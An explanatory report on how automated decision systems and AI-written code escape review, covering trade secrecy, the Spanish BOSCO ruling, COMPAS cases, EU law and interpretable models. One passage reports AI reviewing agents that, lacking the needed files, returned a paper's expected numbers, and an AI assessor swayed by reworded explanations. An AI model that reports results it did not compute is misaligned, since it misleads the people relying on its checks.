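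Testing how well a model performs takes less work than reading its code. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on device software asks manufacturers for a risk analysis, a description of the design and test results, among other documents, but not for source code. Wu and colleagues add that a manufacturer who plans to update an AI device after approval must show that its performance is reproducible. Relying on tests is a sensible way for a regulator to save effort, since a good test can expose a fault in the code, the data or the weights, and it produces a number the regulator can compare with a threshold.

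However, a test's value depends on the cases in it. Mangalam and Kiyono point to analyses of cleared devices showing that the agency authorised many of them based on past records from a single site. If the developer's code leaked information between training and testing, performance on those records would look excellent. A regulator could discover the error only by testing the device on new patients or having someone read the code.

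### More code and less reading

AI has made the shortage of readers worse by producing far more to read. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

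The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers took up much of the extra work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the revert rate, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If people had been catching many faults that immediately break the product, and the automated reviewers had missed them, reverts should have become more common.

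The revert rate is a much weaker measure of slower or less obvious faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and may prefer to patch it. He and colleagues accept that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Because the total number of changes grew, a flat revert rate also means more reverts, and they estimate that the number per developer rose about 1.4 times. The rate would be particularly poor at detecting faults in machine learning code. Data leakage, for example, makes a model look more accurate without crashing anything, so developers have little reason to undo the change that caused it.

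Code review has similarly become less thorough at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People still formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Cleaner code could explain some of this decline, although the fall in both groups suggests that reviewers also had less time.

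At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure measures human involvement rather than review, since a developer can tell an AI system what to fix, correct it, and approve the result without reading the code.

### Whether AI reviewers fill the gap

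AI systems can read more code than people will. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. No journal could have paid people to check that many. Iversen and colleagues' system flagged 609 discrepancies in the 87 NeurIPS papers with code, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Eleven machine learning researchers assessed 120 of its findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial.

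Such a low rate of false alarms makes the system useful to a busy reviewer, but it doesn't show how many faults the system missed. Anyone who wants to rely on a clean result needs to know that number, and measuring it would require papers whose faults researchers already knew.

AI checkers also disagree with each other. In August 2026 the company Hugging Face described an event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Dong and colleagues write that the organisers had to withdraw an accusation against a paper because the check had compared running times in different units.

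Authors can sway an AI reviewer too. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI assistant assessed authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist. The assistant's verdicts became more favourable when the experimenters rewrote the explanations for those answers, although the papers had not changed. In another study, agents that lacked the files for a proper check sometimes returned the expected numbers from the paper instead.

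Dong and colleagues therefore had human reviewers approve every complaint before the authors received it and decide when to close it. The 20 complaints they sent led authors to revise code, supply missing material or explain what they had meant to release. The reviewers eventually closed all 20, though some results remained unverified. This worked for 36 papers that could not appear in the proceedings until their authors had answered. A company that merges thousands of changes a month does not pause for answers in this way. When one AI system writes a change and another reviews it, both may also miss the same errors, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

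## Trade secrets, gaming and the right to see the code

People often cannot read the code behind decisions that affect them because its owner refuses to release it. Owners usually argue that releasing it would discourage investment, help people game the system, or compromise security or privacy. A company may spend years collecting data and tuning a model, while a rival that obtains the finished formula can copy it for free and charge less. If that happened regularly, fewer companies would invest. A court cannot undo a release, because it cannot make rivals forget what they have read.

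Gaming means changing one's behaviour or answers to get a better result than one deserves. Suppose a tax office audits every restaurant that reports less than a fifth of its takings in cash. Once the rule is public, a dishonest owner will report slightly more than a fifth. Source code can also show an attacker how a program checks its input and where it connects to other databases. And a trained model may retain some information about the people in its training data, which is one reason Google's researchers gave for withholding their breast-screening model.

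All of these harms can happen. People who want access mostly dispute how likely the harms are in a given case and how much of a system must stay secret to prevent them.

### When disclosure helps people cheat

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold together. The model must rely on an imperfect proxy for what the decision should depend on. The disclosed information must concern something people can change. For them, the benefit of changing it must outweigh the effort and expense. Finally, the change must improve their result without making them more deserving of it.

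COMPAS mostly fails the second condition. According to the published outline, its formula for violent reoffending relies mainly on a defendant's age and record, which he cannot change. He might improve his result on the vocation and education scale by finding a job, but a court would presumably welcome that. Lying about having a job would be gaming, but a phone call to the employer would expose the lie.

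The ranking formula of the social network X is a better case for secrecy. Someone who knows that a reply counts for far more than a like, as it did in 2023, can write posts designed to start arguments. This takes little effort or money and does not make the posts better, so all four conditions hold.

Secrecy does not reliably stop gaming either. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online forums to work out how the company's system assigned work and acted together to exploit it. In response, Uber found some of the loopholes and repeatedly changed the system.

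A model with many interacting variables is hard to game even after disclosure, because an applicant cannot tell which combination of changes would help. A short rule is easier to game: an applicant who reads "lend if debt is below 35% of income" knows what to aim for, and may pay off a loan or move it into a relative's name. The risk of gaming is therefore a stronger reason not to publish an interpretable model than a complex one, unless the interpretable model uses features that people cannot fake.

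### What trade secrecy is supposed to protect

The law protects trade secrets partly to punish theft and partly to encourage investment. Cofone and Strandburg concentrate on investment, because disclosure ordered by a court or regulator isn't theft, and they ask who paid for the system. If a government agency built it, taxpayers have already covered the cost and the agency has no market to lose. If a company built it to order, the contract price can include the cost of development. The investment argument for secrecy is strong only when a company develops a product for the commercial market or sells a government a largely off-the-shelf product.

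The usual limits on trade secrecy work poorly for decision-making systems. A rival may lawfully buy a machine and take it apart, or invent the same thing independently. The time this takes gives the original inventor a head start, which tends to be longer for inventions that cost more to develop. A scoring system, by contrast, produces thousands of decisions about different people, each of whom normally sees only their own. Rudin and her colleagues had COMPAS scores for a whole Florida county and still could not confirm the formula. Rivals may also lack the data, which the owner may have collected cheaply as a by-product of other business. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the owner's investment justifies.

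Cofone and Strandburg add that a market rewards good products only if buyers can judge them. An agency that buys a risk score may use it for years without learning how good it is, so secrecy may encourage companies to invest in the wrong things. The argument is persuasive in theory, but neither they nor the defenders of secrecy offer much data on how investment would change if companies had to disclose. The effect would also depend on what companies disclosed and to whom, since a company that shows its code to a regulator under a duty of confidence reveals nothing to its rivals.

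An owner's claim that code is a trade secret can also be hard to test. In American and European law, information generally counts as a trade secret only if it is not widely known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An outsider can check the last condition from contracts and the use of passwords, but cannot tell whether the code contains anything unusual or valuable without seeing it. If a judge refuses access because the code is a trade secret, the person disputing that claim loses the means to do so.

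The weights in COMPAS would probably qualify as trade secrets, since Northpointe has never published them. A routine that multiplies five numbers by five weights and adds the results would not, because it is standard textbook material. A company can cover both with a single claim of secrecy. A judge, or an expert bound to confidentiality, could first read the code and decide which parts deserve protection.

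### Decision-makers as agents of the public

Cofone and Strandburg base their main argument on the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose work it cannot easily observe and whose interests differ from its own. A homeowner who pays a builder by the hour has this problem. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the people who develop or use decision-making systems as its agents.

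Government agencies fit this description easily, because they use powers delegated by the public. Private lenders, landlords and employers fit it less well. Cofone and Strandburg argue that anti-discrimination laws, among others, give these businesses duties to the public, which makes them its agents for certain purposes. They acknowledge that the proper extent of these duties is contentious. A reader who thinks lenders owe the public only obedience to the law could still accept much of what follows, because outsiders need information to check whether lenders obey it.

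These agents can let the public down when they design a system. A developer can save money by using a crude proxy, while most of the harm falls on the people it misjudges. A developer may also work hardest on the errors that attract blame. If a court releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the newspapers may report it, but hardly anyone notices a defendant who was kept in jail unnecessarily. Automation moves such choices to an earlier stage rather than removing them. Amazon once trained a tool for screening job applicants on its own past hiring, and the tool put women at a disadvantage.

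Decision-makers have a second opportunity to serve their own interests when someone asks to see the system. Disclosure might expose a poor design and lead to lawsuits or expensive repairs, while most of its benefits go to other people. Decision-makers therefore have a reason to exaggerate the risks of gaming and copying. Without assuming bad faith, Cofone and Strandburg conclude only that courts and regulators should not take such claims at face value or leave the decision about disclosure to the people with the most to hide.

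A regulator needs a way to tell a justified claim to secrecy from a self-serving one. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates, which reveal nothing that a rival could copy or an applicant could exploit. Suppose a benefits agency's program misjudges 100 of every 1,000 applications. If 50 of these errors are wrongful refusals and 50 are wrongful awards, the program may simply be imprecise. But suppose 95 are wrongful refusals, each of which saves the agency money, or the program misjudges 15% of applicants in one district and 5% in another. Under their proposal, the law would then presume that the agency must disclose more unless it could justify the pattern.

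Access to the extra information depends on what each group needs it for. Applicants need to know what they can correct or improve. An oversight body needs enough to judge the quality of the decisions, and can inspect details that would help applicants cheat if they saw them. Competitors could receive less information, or receive it later. Some German authorities have improvised similar arrangements. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, one released the code of a popular voting-advice website only to the person who had asked for it. Another let a requester read the code of an auditing tool on a screen at the ministry.

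The proposal's weak point is its reliance on error rates, which can often be only partly observed. A lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have done so. A court cannot observe whether a defendant it detained would have offended if released. Wrongful refusals and detentions therefore cannot be counted directly, and the decision-maker usually holds the records needed to count the opposite errors. Differences in error rates between groups can also have an innocent explanation. If people in one group default more often than people in another, the rates of false alarms will usually differ even when a given score corresponds to the same probability of default in both groups. This is a good reason to let decision-makers rebut the presumption, but it also means that regulators would spend much of their time arguing about statistics.

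### BOSCO and the Spanish Supreme Court

The Spanish government spent seven years resisting a request for the code of a program it owned. The program, BOSCO, decides who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. It applies fixed rules that people wrote to implement a decree, so it is not a machine learning model.

Spain introduced the discount in 2009. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the conditions, and existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. AlgorithmWatch reports that nearly 1.5 million beneficiaries had approval by then, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme. An estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. Many people had never applied, but BOSCO and the process around it had also turned down more than half a million, some correctly and some wrongly.

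People apply to an electricity company, which submits their details to BOSCO and passes on the answer. Eva Belmonte of Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid, says in Canòdrom's *When the Supreme Court wakes you up from your nap* that no official reviews the result. The company cannot explain a refusal because it has no access to the applicant's data.

Civio discovered the problem by accident. Its staff had needed more than a month to understand the decree, so in 2018 they built an online tool with Spain's competition regulator to tell people whether they qualified. Some users then called to say that their electricity company had refused them even though the tool had found them eligible. Two programs that were supposed to apply the same rules were producing different results, so at least one was wrong.

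Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code, a description of how it was meant to work, and its test results. The ministry did not reply. Spain's Transparency Council ordered it in February 2019 to release the technical documents but not the code, which the council considered intellectual property. The documents were enough to reveal two faults, which Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) describes:

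- Large families qualify whatever their income, but BOSCO still tried to look up their tax records. If they had not consented to this, it returned the message "Calculation can't be performed", and the company passed this on to them.
- People on widows' or widowers' pensions who applied as pensioners got a refusal even if their income was low enough to qualify on that ground. BOSCO did not tell them that they had chosen the wrong category.

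AlgorithmWatch describes the second fault the other way round, saying that BOSCO refused a widowed pensioner who had applied on grounds of income. Civio read the documents, so its version is more likely to be right. In both versions, an applicant lost money because of which box they ticked.

Civio found these faults without the code, by comparing results and reading a specification. It still wanted the code because a specification describes what a program should do, and programmers may have introduced further errors when writing the program. In Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), its lawyer Javier de la Cueva warned that the council's reading of the law would let public bodies develop algorithms out of public view.

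Two lower courts sided with the government, in 2021 and 2024. By then it was relying on security as well as intellectual property. A ministry official argued that someone with the code could mine cryptocurrency on its computers or obtain applicants' personal data. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) summarises a government report that said the damage could extend to the tax agency's data. An expert from the National Cryptologic Centre said that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities.

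Civio replied that only electricity companies could access BOSCO, from controlled environments, and that competent programmers keep passwords in separate files. Civio wanted only the part that decides whether someone qualifies, so the ministry could leave out the code that connects to other databases. The government had also published the code of Radar Covid, its contact-tracing app, without exposing anyone's health data.

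Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio in *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* and ordered the government to hand over the code. The judges accepted that disclosure can carry risks, but held that a public body must show what the risks are in the particular case and weigh them against the public interest. The lower courts had not done this. The Supreme Court reasoned that if a general claim that open code is dangerous were enough, nobody could obtain the code of a public program.

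According to Civio, the government had pointed to a "mere risk of potential harm" to intellectual property without explaining what the harm would be. The judges gave this argument little weight because the state owned BOSCO and was not selling it. Cofone and Strandburg also find no case for trade secrecy in those circumstances. The judges thought that programmers could generally foresee security risks and design for them. They added that openness might improve security, since outsiders could spot weaknesses, but admitted that this was as hypothetical as the government's fears. They also noted that Civio did not need any applicant's personal data to examine the rules.

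Several features of BOSCO strengthened the case for access. It makes the decision itself instead of advising an official, and it gives no reasons. One mistake in its code can deny the discount to thousands of people, which the judges called a "multiplier effect". No independent authority checks such programs. The judges described access to public information as a constitutional right and wrote that authorities must explain in an understandable way how their algorithms work.

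Other countries have been less willing to release source code. France has treated it as a public document since 2016, but its courts have sometimes blocked access. A Dutch court refused to release the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by FSFE, a group that campaigns for free software.

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its *Management Report 2025*, which lists enforcement of the ruling among its aims for 2026. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described a €25,000 grant from the Digital Freedom Fund for Civio to record which public bodies were not complying with the ruling and what excuses they gave. Civio was preparing new requests, including for algorithms used in social security and the public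 employment services. Vink does not mention any handover of BOSCO's code.

The ruling may also be less useful when a public body uses machine learning. BOSCO's code contains the rules that decide each application, so a programmer who knows the decree could check the code against it line by line. If the ministry had instead trained a model on past applications, the code would not contain those rules, and the duty to explain decisions clearly would matter more to an applicant.

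### Two defendants in American courts

In the United States, the hardest disputes over access arise in criminal cases. Katyal (2019) complains in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. Two state courts reached quite different results.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores. Northpointe would not reveal how it calculated them, so Loomis argued that he could not test whether they were accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records that COMPAS used, and that the sentencing judge had other sufficient reasons. The court required future COMPAS reports to carry written warnings,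 including that the company keeps its method secret and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Checking the answers is useful, since a typing error can change a score. But even if every answer is right, a defendant cannot tell whether the software added up the points correctly or gave too much weight to his age. The warnings do not solve this, because a judge who is warned to be careful still does not know how far wrong the score might be.

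Corey Pickett, accused of a murder in New Jersey, fared better. Prosecutors planned to use TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular suspect. Its maker, Cybergenetics, would let his experts inspect the code only under tight restrictions. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered access to the code and to records of testing, bugs and changes, under a protective order keeping them confidential. The judges held that a defendant challenging the reliability of new software of this kind is entitled to the code if he shows a specific need for it. They knew that outsiders had found faults in similar programs after gaining access to their code.

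The two cases differed in their circumstances as well as in the judges' attitudes. Pickett asked for the code before trial, to prepare for a hearing on whether the evidence was reliable enough to use. Loomis had pleaded guilty and was objecting to one of several things a judge had considered when sentencing him. In American courts, the rules of evidence are generally much looser at sentencing than at trial. Even so, *Pickett* shows that the court in *Loomis* could have let a defence expert examine COMPAS under a confidentiality order, without Northpointe losing anything to its rivals.

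Even with access, reviewing TrueAllele's code would have been difficult. It has about 170,000 lines, and a reviewer who got through ten an hour would need about eight and a half working years to finish. The records of bugs and tests are valuable partly because they help a reviewer decide where to start.

Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would have required machine output offered as evidence without an expert witness to meet the standards that apply to experts, such as sufficient data and reliable methods. Simple scientific instruments would have been exempt. The judiciary's rule-makers sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. The rule would not have helped either defendant, because both were in state courts. It also did not include a right to source code, though a prosecutor who has to prove that a program is reliable may find it harder to keep the code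 secret.

### Explanations and inspections in European law

European Union law gives individuals a right to an explanation, which need not include any code. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

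The judges held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of her personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have passed with a higher income. For a person who wants to correct a mistake or apply again, this is often more useful than source code, though she has to trust that the explanation matches what the model computed.

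The judges also dealt with trade secrets in a way that largely avoids the paradox. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access if it would endanger a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the regulation.

The EU's AI Act lets regulators, but not the public, see source code, and only as a last resort. The rule covers high-risk systems, which include many used in credit, hiring and public benefits. A national authority may demand the code only if it needs it to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and only after it has exhausted tests and checks of the developer's data and documents or found them insufficient. The authority must keep what it learns confidential. Separate provisions give it access to the documentation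 and the data used for training and testing. This order makes sense for learned models, because a test may reveal a fault that nobody could find in the code, but it means that an authority may see the code late, after relying on documents that the developer wrote.

The requirements for these high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Until then, authorities have no requirements in force to check the code against. The delay does not affect general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can request source code when it evaluates such a model.

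The Act probably would not cover BOSCO. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A Spanish family refused a discount by such a program would still have to rely on the transparency law that Civio spent seven years enforcing.

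## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Courts and companies would have less to fight over if the model were short enough to print, because a defendant could check a list of three rules without a court order. Rudin's case for such models includes several practical advantages like this one, but it starts with accuracy.

She argues that when the data has meaningful features, a carefully built simple model tends to predict about as well as a black box. Tuning a single algorithm can change the results more than switching to another one. When she wrote, she had worked in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She also expects this on theoretical grounds, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

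An interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box has other advantages. People can find and fix its faults, combine its output with facts it leaves out, and have fewer inputs to enter incorrectly. An after-the-fact explanation of a black box is a poor substitute because it may not match what the black box computes. Rudin therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the black box.

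Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider interpretability probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and for output that a person can check and correct, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan. They also do not promise that people will trust an interpretable model, since someone who can read it may decide against trusting it.

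### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is the short rule list that CORELS derived from Broward County records. Angelino and colleagues tested such lists on the records of 6,907 people. They split the records into ten groups and, for each group, tested the best list found on the other nine. The lists had three or four rules. A COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 counted as a prediction that the person would face a new charge within two years.

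| | CORELS rule lists | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | age, sex, prior offences | two ages and 26 questionnaire items for the general score |
| Built from | Broward County records | experts' surveys and research |
| Average error rate | 33.5% | 34.0% |
| Standard deviation across the ten tests | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Cost to a court | free | software licence |

The count of 26 items comes from the documentation that Rudin and colleagues used to reconstruct the score. Critics usually cite 130 or more. The company, now called equivant, objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 questions concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score.

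The half-point difference in error rates is negligible. It amounts to three or four people in a test group of about 690, and chance alone makes accuracy in a group that size vary by about 1.8 points. Random forests and seven other methods did about as well. Even a list that used only age and prior offences had comparable accuracy.

The two models also made similar errors by race. Both wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants and missed more of the white defendants who did face one. Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes, on average 4.4 against 2.6. People have argued for years about what produces the disparity in COMPAS, but anyone can see that age and past crimes produce it in the rule list, and can argue about whether a court should use them.

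The data limits what this comparison can prove. An error rate of a third is poor, given that a model predicting no new charge for anyone would have been wrong about 46% of the time. When the records have so little predictive value, good and bad methods may have similar error rates. Turning a ten-point score into a yes or no also discards some of the information that COMPAS gives a judge. And CORELS was trained on data from the same county and years as its test cases, whereas COMPAS was not. A fairer test would apply the rules in another county.

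The records are also flawed. A new charge depends on whom the police arrest and what prosecutors do, as well as on whether someone committed a crime. Research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes such data as the product of noisy measurement, individual judgement and local context. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies an important mistake in the Broward files, which the news organisation ProPublica assembled. ProPublica left out people it could not follow for two years unless they had reoffended, so the files contain too many reoffenders. CORELS could adapt to that inflated rate, but the COMPAS cut-off was fixed. The comparison is good evidence that the long questionnaire added no measurable accuracy in Broward County, but weak evidence that the same three rules would work elsewhere.

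### Typing errors

Long forms also give people more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a clerk gets 1% of entries wrong, independently of each other. A form with 130 entries is free of errors with probability 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms contain at least one error. The result depends heavily on how many entries count:

| Entries | Example | Forms with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
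| 130 | Rudin's figure for COMPAS | 73% |
| 28 | inputs to the general COMPAS score, by its documentation | 25% |
| 9 | the Arnold Foundation's court score | 9% |
| 3 | the CORELS rule list | 3% |

If equivant is right about which questions matter, 25% is the better estimate for COMPAS. That is still eight times the rate for three entries. But Rudin assumed the 1% rather than measuring it, and many errors would barely change a long score. Errors in a short model are rarer, but each can affect the prediction more. Under the three rules, recording four prior offences as three can reverse the prediction.

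The stronger argument is that people can catch errors in a short model, as a defendant could with the three rules. Rudin, Wang and Coker found people in Broward County with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, but could not tell whether someone had entered the data wrongly, the software had miscalculated, or the score was correct.

Transparency does not guarantee that anyone will check a score. Courts have miscalculated even the Arnold Foundation's short, published score in serious cases. Rudin and colleagues also mention a scoring error that led to the release of a dangerous person, who committed a murder while on bail. Angelino and colleagues suggest filling in forms automatically from electronic records. This would also help with long forms, except for questions such as how hard someone finds it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage.

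### Facts the model leaves out

A judge often has information that the model does not use, and must decide how much it should change the estimated risk. Rudin presents a points system for the risk of arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for having two or more prior arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, among other items. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests and nothing else on the list scores 2, which means a 73.1% risk of arrest. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

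Suppose the judge learns that this man has just found steady work. The points system doesn't include employment, so the judge can take the job into account without counting it twice. COMPAS has a scale for vocation and education, so a judge who lowers its estimate because of the job may be counting it twice.

The judge still does not know how many points a job is worth. The readable score prevents double counting, but the judge's adjustment improves the prediction only if judges weigh such facts well, and they may not.

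### Asthma and pneumonia

The best evidence that people can find and repair faults comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a simple weighted sum into a probability.

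Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients. Another method in the study produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to send people with asthma home would have withheld the care that had kept them alive.

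Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care. The prediction was correct for those patients and would have become wrong only once doctors acted on it. A model can therefore be highly accurate on past records and still be dangerous to use.

The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, for example by removing that feature. They rejected the network instead because they could not tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive care, and the network would have recommended sending them home too.

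Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model called a GA2M on one of the data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model has a graph for each feature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the predicted risk, and heat maps for a few pairs of features. It adds up the values from these to make a prediction. They also tried this kind of model on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

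| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, another black box | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Graphs for single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M matched or beat the black boxes in the table. The old neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

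The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but this time a doctor could see it on a graph and delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, probably for similar reasons. According to a later AAAS account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody knew, because the readable rules did not include it, so the project's fear of unknown faults was reasonable.

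A readable model shows a suspicious pattern without explaining it. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) argues that transparency alone does not provide causal understanding. Somebody had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognise the mistake, and no data shows how high the redrawn graph should go. Size is another obstacle. The hospital readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues presented only the six most important ones for each of three patients. A fault in a minor term could stay hidden, much as it would in a black box.

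Developers can also sometimes find such a fault without an interpretable model. Rudin describes a neural network for detecting pneumonia that relied partly on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. Its developers noticed this, and she concedes that an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed it.

### Manholes in New York

Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. In the pneumonia model, the graph for heart rate had a strange shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the records gave a rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not recorded normal values. Someone who finds a problem like this can correct the data and retrain the model, which may make it more accurate.

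Her main example is a project that Columbia University and Con Edison, New York's electricity company, began in 2004 to predict which parts of the grid would fail, including which manholes in Manhattan might catch fire or explode. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes how the researchers worked with old and untidy records, such as dispatchers' shorthand notes. They chose features that engineers would understand, so the engineers could troubleshoot the model and suggest additions.

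*Report cards for manholes*, by Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, describes a tool that produced a profile of each manhole for experts to examine. It helped them remove outliers and features that only seemed to predict danger. For instance, crews might write many notes about a manhole they visit often, even if it is no more likely to explode.

Rudin reports that on a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, and the most accurate models they found were sparse ones with meaningful features. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues generalise this to "interpretability often begets accuracy".

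The mechanism is convincing, but the project is weak evidence of how large its effect is. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and no other team cleaned the same data while using a black box. Some of the improvement may have come from the profiles, which could accompany a black box too. But a black box would not show the weight on each feature, and an engineer who sees an absurd weight knows where to look in the data.

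### Two proposals for the law

Rudin suggests two policies based on her argument. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway could count as false advertising. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether any gain in accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability.

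The ban is narrower than her argument. In the 1990s, the pneumonia project had no interpretable model that matched the network's AUC of 0.86, so the ban would have allowed the network despite the dangerous pattern it had learned about asthma.

Both proposals also depend on someone searching hard for an alternative. Rudin gives this job to the seller, who would profit from a careless search. She complains that researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the methods they compare against, and a company has even more reason to do so. She expects the risk of criticism to discourage careless searches, but critics would need the data, which the seller often owns. A regulator could give qualified outsiders access to the data or hold a competition, as FICO did.

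CORELS can prove that no rule list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data, which is better than a seller's promise to have searched. But the proof doesn't cover other conditions or other kinds of model, such as points systems, so a seller could use CORELS honestly and still miss a good alternative.

Someone must also decide what "equally accurate" means. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable additive model, and describes the difference as a real loss. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box would correctly rank about 17 more than the additive model. A regulator might accept that gap in lending but not in cancer screening. A small test can also make a real difference look like chance. A workable law would have to set the permitted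 gap and the minimum number of test cases in advance.

The accuracy gap between an interpretable model and a black box can be concentrated in a subset of cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares interpretable rules with XGBoost on 21,574 kidneys from deceased donors. The rules added essentially no error on kidneys that two models certified, and most of the extra error came from those that only one certified. A ban based on overall accuracy would treat both groups alike. A more sensible policy would require the rules for the first group and permit a black box for the second, and the study's own system passes some kidneys to XGBoost.

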